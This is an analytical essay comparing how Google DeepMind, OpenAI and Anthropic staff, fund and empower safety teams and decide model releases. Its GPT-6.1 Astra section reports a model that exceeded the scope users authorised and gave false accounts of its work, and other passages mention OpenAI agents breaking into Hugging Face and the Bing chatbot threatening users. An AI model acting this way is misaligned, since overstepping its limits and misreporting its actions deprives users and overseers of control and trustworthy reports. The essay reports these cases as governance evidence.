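A board or trust that can stop a release still needs someone to tell it when a model is dangerous. At Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, this is mainly the job of employees whom the company's managers hire, equip and can dismiss. How well they can do it depends on whom they report to, how many people and chips they have, whether they can examine models before release, and whether they may publish their findings.

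### Google's risk testers

In August 2026 Google announced in an internal email that it was moving DeepMind's responsibility team, roughly 90 people, to global affairs, its lobbying and public policy arm, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as whether a model would help someone make a weapon. It also studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. DIGITIMES dated the transfer to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganisation.

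Some research groups stayed in DeepMind, presumably including those that work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Members of the responsibility team asked to join the groups that stayed, and Google turned some of them down.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google staff told managers they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building, which could make them worse at detecting threats. A tester who knows that developers have just added many biology papers to the training data knows where to look for trouble, and one who sees an early version of the model can object while there is still time to retrain it. People tend to learn such things by working alongside the developers. Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them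 shape safety across its models and products.

In 2024, Google had argued for the opposite arrangement. *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Both arguments are reasonable. The manager who runs Gemini wants it to ship, so testers may find it easier to give bad news from another part of the company. But global affairs also has reason to dislike bad news, because it has to defend Google's reputation with governments.

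AI companies have grouped safety work with policy work before. According to OODA Loop, a news digest, Google's Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI Principles, was part of global affairs until it lost its leader and Google restructured it in early 2024. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, oversaw legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to a short Stanford biography. Fortune reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, about 15 people who test models for dangerous abilities, was part of the company's policy arm.

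The new reporting line is less unusual than the coverage suggested, and it does not prove that Google wanted weaker testing. If the testers still get early versions of Gemini and enough time with them, the move may do little harm. But Google, as the parent company, can decide where DeepMind's testers work, while Anthropic's own managers decided where to put theirs.

### What Google's researchers may say

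Google's best-known dispute with its in-house critics took place at Google Brain, before Google merged it with DeepMind. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Brain's ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru and several colleagues wrote a paper warning that ever larger language models absorb prejudice from their training text, use a lot of energy and produce fluent text that can mislead readers. Google executives demanded that she retract it or remove the Google authors' names, according to Fortune (2021). Gebru said Google then fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

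Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported that she had used software to scan emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google said Mitchell had removed confidential documents and other employees' private data from its network. It put its ethics teams under Marian Croak, a senior scientist, so they no longer answered to the manager who had dismissed Gebru. Executives also promised that, before July 2021, they would change how Google reviewed its scientists' work, according to a recording described in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (The Star, 2021).

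Neither woman worked for DeepMind, which was then a separate unit, so the episode is evidence of how Google treated critics it managed directly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind's own researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI and persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One employee said that DeepMind had blocked research showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than rivals, and had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

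Every lab keeps trade secrets, and delaying a paper on training methods by six months does the public little harm. Blocking a comparison that made Gemini look less safe is more serious, because customers and regulators could have used it. But the claim that it was blocked comes from one anonymous employee, and the ChatGPT example suggests that DeepMind was avoiding controversy in general as well as protecting its product.

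Many DeepMind staff in London have also signed contracts that forbid them to criticise Google, even after they leave. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. Staff have petitioned managers to remove it. Google says it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety and does not plan to enforce the clause against people who have left. It has dropped the clause from new contracts but has not amended the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

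British law overrides any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health and safety. A researcher who thought Google was testing a model too hastily might not know whether that concern qualified. One employee argued that a clause Google couldn't enforce could only be there to intimidate people.

OpenAI and Anthropic have used such terms too. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days and released former staff from the promise. That summer Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. In October 2024 it promised in its safety framework not to use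 such clauses to discourage public criticism on safety. Both labs acted faster than Google, although OpenAI did so only after the press reports.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

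The promise was less generous than it sounded, because it covered only computing power the lab had already secured. Suppose a lab has secured 100 units when it makes such a promise, and the team will receive 20 of them over four years, or 5 a year. If the lab uses 50 units in the first year and 400 in the fourth, the team's share falls from 10% to just over 1%, even though the lab has kept its promise.

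OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the computing power it was promised, according to people who spoke to Fortune in May 2024. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike resigned that month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and later joined Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The promise had no schedule or outside auditor, and OpenAI published no figures that would let anyone check whether it was kept.

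DeepMind has made no comparable public promise, so outsiders cannot tell whether its safety researchers have done better or worse. Google has much more computing power than OpenAI had in 2023, but Gemini's developers and Google's products compete for it.

### The teams OpenAI reorganised

Superalignment was the first of several safety teams that OpenAI closed or merged. In October 2024 it broke up a team that had studied whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the seven employees of that team elsewhere. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI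 just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, connected the change to a wider effort to spread safety work across OpenAI's research and product teams.

OpenAI went further in July 2026, merging safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The merger could give safety researchers earlier access to new models, which DeepMind's testers feared losing. It also made one executive responsible for both improving models and finding reasons to hold them back.

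In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes (Dent 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned soon afterwards and wrote in The Atlantic that labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

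The number of closed teams is a crude measure of safety work, because people may do the same job under another manager. But OpenAI's safety staff have clearly lacked stability. A team that spent a year recruiting and planning its research could expect to be under a different boss, or disbanded, a year later.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in early October. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that OpenAI had let examine its records after its agents broke into Hugging Face. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quoted him as saying that OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to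 outside safety groups. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to revoke that access.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader agreed "strongly" with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued access for outside evaluators, and denied that OpenAI fired people for raising concerns. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

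The dispute resembles Mitchell's at Google. In both cases, the company accused a critic of mishandling information, the critic called the reason a pretext or pointed to an earlier grievance, and outsiders have too little evidence to judge. Employers have to protect confidential data, but people who investigate their own company are more likely than others to handle it, so confidentiality rules are also a convenient excuse for getting rid of them.

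OpenAI's researchers had somewhere to appeal. They addressed their letter to the company's safety oversight groups, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does not answer to the managers who dismissed them. DeepMind's staff can complain to their managers, to Google's internal councils or to the press.

### Anthropic's safety staff

Anthropic has had fewer public disputes with its safety researchers than OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, several of them because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. It has since hired others who left for similar reasons, including Leike, who leads alignment research there. Staff who share the founders' outlook have less to disagree about, regardless of which partner supplies the company's chips.

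Anthropic's safety teams still have limited independence from management. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its responsible scaling officer, the person who checks that the company follows its safety framework. Kaplan is also a co-founder and its chief science officer, a double role much like the one OpenAI created in 2026. Anthropic has not promised its safety teams a fixed share of computing power.

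NPR reported that the Hugging Face attack contributed to the September 2026 resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly about where the technology was heading. The attack was OpenAI's, which suggests that the researcher was more worried about the industry than about how Anthropic treated its safety staff. A lack of public disputes can also mean that disagreements stay inside the company, as they might at a lab whose employees hold valuable shares.

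| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Risk testers to Google's global affairs, researchers to DeepMind | Safety and research under one vice president since July 2026 | Head of safety-framework compliance was also chief science officer; red team in the policy arm in 2025 |
| Staff and computing power | About 90 people in the transferred team, no public share of computing power | Reportedly broke its 20% promise, then repeatedly moved staff | No public share of computing power |
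| Access before release | Tests Gemini models, but staff fear a narrower view | Tests models, reportedly with less time before some releases | Tests models for dangerous abilities |
| Freedom to publish | Six-month wait for some papers, old contracts still ban criticism | Former staff released from the ban, but three researchers dismissed after working with outsiders | Safety framework promised not to discourage public criticism |

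### Did a partner cause any of this?

No published account of OpenAI's closures and dismissals names Microsoft as a cause. The people who described the chip shortage blamed OpenAI's leaders, although Microsoft supplied the chips. The three researchers dismissed in October blamed OpenAI's own corporate interests.

The timing also suggests that Microsoft was not behind the closures. If it had been, they should have become rarer after its hold over OpenAI weakened in April 2026, but the largest reorganisation came three months later. This is only a rough test, since OpenAI was also preparing to go public, which creates its own pressure.

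Microsoft may have indirectly weakened OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023. Its hiring offer helped bring about the settlement in which Sutskever lost his board seat, which left the team without a leader on the board. The team lasted another six months. OpenAI might have refused the team's requests for chips anyway, because it was trying to keep up with demand for ChatGPT, but it would have been harder to refuse a director.

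Large technology companies have also closed such teams of their own. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in March 2023, while keeping a central Office of Responsible AI, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November. Managers in very different companies seem to close these teams when they want to ship AI products faster. An owner can force a lab to do this, but a partnered lab's managers often do it themselves.

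### Grading the labs

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades leading developers. Its staff collect evidence from company documents, outside research and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of independent AI and governance experts then gives each company a letter grade in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The overall grade is an average. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators and eight reviewers.

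| Lab | Position | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partnered | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Partnered | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Owned | D+ | C- | C |
| xAI | Controlled by Elon Musk | D- | D | D |
| Meta | Builds its models in-house | F | D | D |

In December 2025 the two partnered labs scored above DeepMind, but by less than one full grade. DeepMind and OpenAI had the same grade a year earlier and neither changed owners in between, so a change of owner did not cause the gap between them. No company scored above a D for existential safety, the area closest to Superalignment's intended work. These grades predate OpenAI's 2026 reorganisations and the transfer at Google.

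Another reason the index is a poor measure of how ownership affects safety is that its governance area includes a company's legal structure and stated purpose, so Anthropic gets credit for being a public benefit corporation with a trust. Using the overall grades to show that such companies are safer would therefore be partly circular. The grades also depend on what outsiders can see. A lab that publishes less can score lower even if its private testing is excellent, and a lab with ordinary testing can raise its grade by cooperating with the questionnaire.

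Three labs are too few to settle the question, even if the grades were perfectly accurate. If ownership made no difference and the labs' order were random, the only owned lab would still come last one time in three. The labs also differ in their founders, age, size, products and finances, any of which could explain a gap of half a grade. Anthropic is the hardest case to interpret because its founders, who cared enough about safety to leave another lab, also chose the partnership structure. Their priorities could have produced both the structure and the grades.

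Researchers would learn more from a lab that changed hands while its staff and products stayed much the same, but few labs have. Inflection stopped competing at the frontier when Microsoft hired most of its staff, so it is no longer a useful comparison. Musk made xAI part of SpaceX in 2026, but he already controlled both companies, so the merger did not change who had final authority over xAI's safety staff.

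## Who decides when a model is released

Safety staff can recommend delaying a model, but someone more senior decides whether to launch it. At an owned lab, the parent company has the final say. A partnered lab decides for itself, although a partner with a licence to the model may be able to launch it without the lab's agreement.

### From finished model to launch

At Google DeepMind, a group outside the team that built a model tests it for dangerous abilities and reports to the lab's Responsibility and Safety Council. The testers keep some of their questions from the developers, who might otherwise train the model to pass. When DeepMind revised its safety framework in 2025, it promised that if a model reached one of its danger thresholds, a governance body would have to approve the safety case before general release, but it did not name the body. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run the lab since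 Demis Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive in August 2026, answers to Sundar Pichai, so Pichai can order a launch that the lab opposes.

At OpenAI, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt the release. Under Anthropic's framework of October 2024, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided together. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing a model, but they did not need the trustees' approval.

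| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic (2024 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The lab's head, under Google's chief executive | The chief executive or his delegate | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
| Who can stop a launch | Google's chief executive | The Foundation's safety committee | The board, most of which the Trust elects |
| Who else can launch the model | Google | Microsoft, in its own products | Nobody, as far as is known |

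### The Deployment Safety Board

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board, because two companies launching the same models would need a common check. Microsoft described the board to the British government ahead of the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. A model that crossed one of the companies' agreed capability thresholds had to go to the board before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Teams from both companies wrote up how they had found, measured and reduced the risks, including by attacking the model to see how it failed. Microsoft then reviewed its own product separately, because filters and usage limits can make a product safer than the model inside it.

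Neither company is known to have published the thresholds, the board's membership or its voting rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's representatives alone could have blocked a Microsoft launch.

A dangerous model is more likely to be released if either company can launch it than if both must agree. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each company, judging independently, would wrongly clear it 10% of the time. If only the lab can launch, the model is released 10% of the time. If either company can launch, it is released whenever at least one of them is wrong, which happens 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If both must agree, it is released 1% of the time. When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, a problem the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse.

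In practice, the gap would be smaller because Microsoft and OpenAI shared test results, so they would often have been wrong about the same models. Requiring both to agree also holds back more models that are safe.

Microsoft told the British government that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of testing. During those months, some people outside the two companies were using an early version.

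### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Roose (2024) of the New York Times that he was told Microsoft had not obtained the joint board's approval. By his account, the board found out about the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

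Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, a denial that appears in the NZ Herald's reprint of the Times story. After publication, Shaw confirmed that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

Shaw had also said that a "predecessor" of the safety board approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement to the British government that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and that the board itself had reviewed GPT-4. The board may only have changed its name, or it may have been less established in 2022 than Microsoft later implied.

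Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, adds that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. If that is right, people at OpenAI knew about the plan and could not stop it, and Microsoft is very unlikely to have simply overlooked the rule.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. Madhyamam reports that Tasha McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. The journalist Keach Hagey wrote in 2025 that an employee stopped a director in the hallway as the director was leaving a six-hour meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three contested features of GPT-4. When Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the safety board had approved only one.

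The nonprofit's directors therefore had two separate problems. Microsoft had launched without approval, and their own chief executive had not given them a reliable account of what the joint board had approved. Even an independent board can do little to oversee releases if it has to rely on hallway conversations for information.

The test itself probably did little harm. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Elon Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. She nevertheless said that the model had not posed a huge risk. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she was worried about the precedent, because she wanted the company to have safety processes that people followed reliably before models became more powerful.

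Microsoft's managers were willing to release an imperfect product. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, who said in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot that month. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. A board that had examined the reports from India of the chatbot's strange behavior might have asked for that limit before the launch.

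A partner can use money or chips to pressure a lab into changing a decision, but in the India case Microsoft could act without a decision from OpenAI. The joint board still had all its powers, and the only known consequence of ignoring it was that it gave its approval afterwards.

### What Microsoft's licence allows

The terms of the licence have changed several times since then. In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) said that it could use OpenAI's models and the infrastructure behind them in its own products, such as the Copilot assistant. According to OpenAI and Microsoft's announcement, the October 2025 agreement extended these rights to models developed after OpenAI reaches AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware.

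Microsoft kept its right to use OpenAI's models after losing exclusivity in April 2026. New OpenAI products also still ship first on Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to.

The published terms are least clear about models that OpenAI decides not to release. In October 2025 the companies defined research as the confidential methods behind the models, and they included models meant only for internal use or research in that category. Microsoft would have rights to research until 2030, or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. A right to learn the methods may not let Microsoft sell the resulting models. A model that OpenAI built for sale and then withdrew might instead count as an ordinary model, which Microsoft can use through 2032.

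Microsoft's summary of the April 2026 amendment covers only models and products, so outsiders cannot tell whether the amendment kept the research rights or the condition about guardrails. The companies never said publicly who would judge whether the guardrails were appropriate.

Microsoft could have an honest reason to launch a model that OpenAI would hold back. OpenAI might delay a model because it sometimes does more than users have authorised. Microsoft could put the same model into Copilot with fewer permissions and stricter filters, and sincerely conclude that the product was safe. Its incentives would also differ, because its customers might be waiting, a rival might have launched, and OpenAI would share the blame if the model caused harm. If Microsoft went ahead, OpenAI would lose sales by waiting, and the public would be exposed to the model anyway.

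OpenAI's safety committee might not be able to stop Microsoft from releasing an OpenAI model. The agreement with the California Attorney General describes the committee as overseeing safety practices at OpenAI "and its controlled affiliates", and OpenAI does not control Microsoft. The committee could perhaps tell OpenAI not to hand over a model, but OpenAI might breach the licence by obeying. The Deployment Safety Board was designed for disagreements over release, but Microsoft did not mention it in its public summaries of the October 2025 and April 2026 terms, so it is unclear whether the board still meets.

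A launch against OpenAI's wishes still looks unlikely. Microsoft would risk the value of its large stake in OpenAI, and it would probably want help from OpenAI's engineers to run a new model well. It also has its own reviewers, including a Responsible AI Council that its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, led in 2023. No later case like the one in India has become public. But these are reasons for Microsoft to hold back by choice, much like those a parent company might have for leaving its lab alone.

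Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's models but have no known right to launch one that Anthropic has withheld. Anthropic is therefore more independent of its partners on release decisions than OpenAI is of Microsoft.

### A launch date before the tests

OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, without a partner's help. Its leaders set a launch date in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's new procedure for assessing catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

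The testers had about a week, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted in July 2024, or nine days, according to Fortune (2024). Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. One person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The Safety Advisory Group, which was supposed to study the results and advise the company's leaders, was warned that it would have little time to do so.

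OpenAI's defence has some substance. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, and that the team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April the team had also agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This let the company keep its launch date without launching an unsafe model. The same employee conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it.

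The Wall Street Journal later reported that a further analysis, done after the launch, had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In August 2024, OpenAI published a rating of medium risk for persuasion, which its rules permitted. The two accounts conflict, but the analysis the Journal described came too late to inform the decision to launch.

The Post's sources blamed OpenAI's own leaders for the rush, not Microsoft. The commercial pressure came from the lab itself rather than its partner, and the launch date suggests that competition with Google was a large part of it. Large fixed bills for computing power would make such a date harder to move today.

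The problem continued after GPT-4o. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, drawing on a Financial Times report from April 2025, said testers were getting only days with new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called this reckless. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automated tests can save a lot of time on known risks, but they help less with a new ability that nobody has thought to test for.

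### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and let free users of its Gemini app try it within days. It published no safety documentation with the model, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. It had also signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how it managed severe risks.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. On April 16 Google published a six-page card, which outside researchers criticised for giving little detail about the tests. Google later issued a longer report. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.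 Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models went through rigorous checks.

There is no good evidence that Google skipped the tests. Its distinction between experimental and finished models is reasonable for a trial with a few hundred people, but much less so for a free app with a huge audience, because people can misuse a model in the same way whatever its maker calls it. For three weeks, nobody outside Google could check whether the company had good grounds for releasing the model.

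Partnered labs have also released products without a safety report at launch. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in early February 2025 and published its safety report more than three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Google's late report was for a more important model, but the difference between the two companies is small and gives little evidence about the effect of ownership.

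### Delays at Google

Google was once the most cautious large AI company about chatbots. Around 2020, two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, built a chatbot called Meena and asked to show it to the public. According to a later Wall Street Journal account, executives repeatedly refused because it did not meet Google's safety and fairness standards. Both men left in 2021 to found their own company. In this case a rich owner held back a promising product, as the patient-owner argument predicts.

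Google became less cautious about releases when ChatGPT threatened its search business. In January 2023 the New York Times reported on a company presentation with proposals for a faster review process and a "recalibrated" level of acceptable risk. Google launched its chatbot, Bard, two months later. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the responsible innovation team, had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior executives, who approved a limited experimental launch.

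DeepMind was still a separate unit when Bard launched, so neither case shows how its own managers would have decided. But the people who approved Bard came from product, research and business, and the safety reviewers could only advise them.

Google DeepMind has delayed some models for safety since then. In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, and said it would finish safety checks, including tests by outsiders, before releasing it widely. The model came out in February 2024. Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay, since The Information had reported that Gemini struggled with questions in languages other than English.

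The clearest example is Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. Google presented it in May 2025 but gave it only to selected testers, saying it wanted more time for safety evaluations and expert advice. It released the model on August 1 to subscribers paying about $250 a month. At release, Google said the model had reached an early warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it had added safeguards as a precaution. In November 2025, Google held back the Deep Think version of Gemini 3 for about two weeks, again for safety testing.

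An owned lab can therefore delay a model for more than two months over safety. The cost to Google was modest, because Deep Think was an expensive extra for a small group of subscribers and the ordinary version of Gemini stayed on sale throughout. Google has not publicly shelved a flagship Gemini model over safety, and the missed deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro had other causes. It may have stopped models privately.

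### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided not to release it to the general public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. The first members of this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

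The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic's caution therefore had a real basis, though the danger may have been narrower than the first headlines suggested.

On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The company had withheld the more dangerous abilities from the public for about two months, until it had a way to limit them, so its decision passed the durability test.

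It is also the best evidence so far that Anthropic can withhold a model its partners would like to sell. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all earn fees when their cloud customers use Claude, and many of those customers would presumably have paid for the stronger model. There is no public sign that any of the three tried to change Anthropic's mind.

The test was still easier than it looks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the few companies that got to use Mythos, and they could repair their products with it while competitors outside the programme waited. A lab short of chips also gives up less revenue by withholding one model, because it can use the same chips to serve its other models. Partners might have complained more if they had had no access and had lost months of sales.

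### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further in September 2026 and cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety.

OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope users had authorised, and the other tested how it reported what it had done. The two faults are more serious together, because a user can correct a model that exceeds its instructions and reports doing so, but may never discover the problem if the model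 also gives a false account of its work.

The decision had a commercial cost. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model handles without human help. Business customers pay the most to automate those tasks. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a strong new model to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. As a result, customers waited roughly a month longer than planned for an improved version.

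The cancellation, two months after OpenAI merged its safety and research groups in July, is some evidence that the merger did not silence the safety staff. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and releasing a more deceptive model that autumn could have been disastrous for its reputation, so a quieter year would be a better test of the new arrangements.

This was the first public case in which Microsoft's licence was relevant. OpenAI had built a model for sale and then decided not to sell it, and the published terms do not clearly stop Microsoft from using such a model in its own products. No report suggests that Microsoft tried to. It had little reason to, because a replacement was due within weeks, so the case doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI withheld its only frontier model for a year.

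Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit, noting that it had also recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. But he objected that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The objection also applies to Google and Anthropic, which each chose to delay a model for safety and could have launched it instead.

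## One military contract demand, three labs

Labs' release decisions are hard to compare because each lab was weighing a different model. Their power to refuse certain uses is easier to compare, because in early 2026 the US military asked several AI companies to accept the same contract term. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI and Google accepted.

### The demand

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to add "any lawful use" language to all its contracts for AI services within 180 days. A company that accepts this language cannot prohibit any lawful military use of its AI.

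American law allows many military uses of AI. No statute bans weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval, and Congress wrote the surveillance laws before software could turn millions of lawfully collected records into a profile of each person in them.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, a ban on both would hardly have limited it, and the dispute was mainly about who decides how the military uses AI. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the government's position, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military cannot plan around a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a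 serious argument, since voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over who runs an AI company.

### Anthropic's refusal

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The usage policy for the military's version of Claude already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

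Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The limits were contract terms, and the partner platforms that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had also agreed to them, so a partner could not simply waive them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions before Claude could join a new military AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael by email that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that if used for mass surveillance it could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

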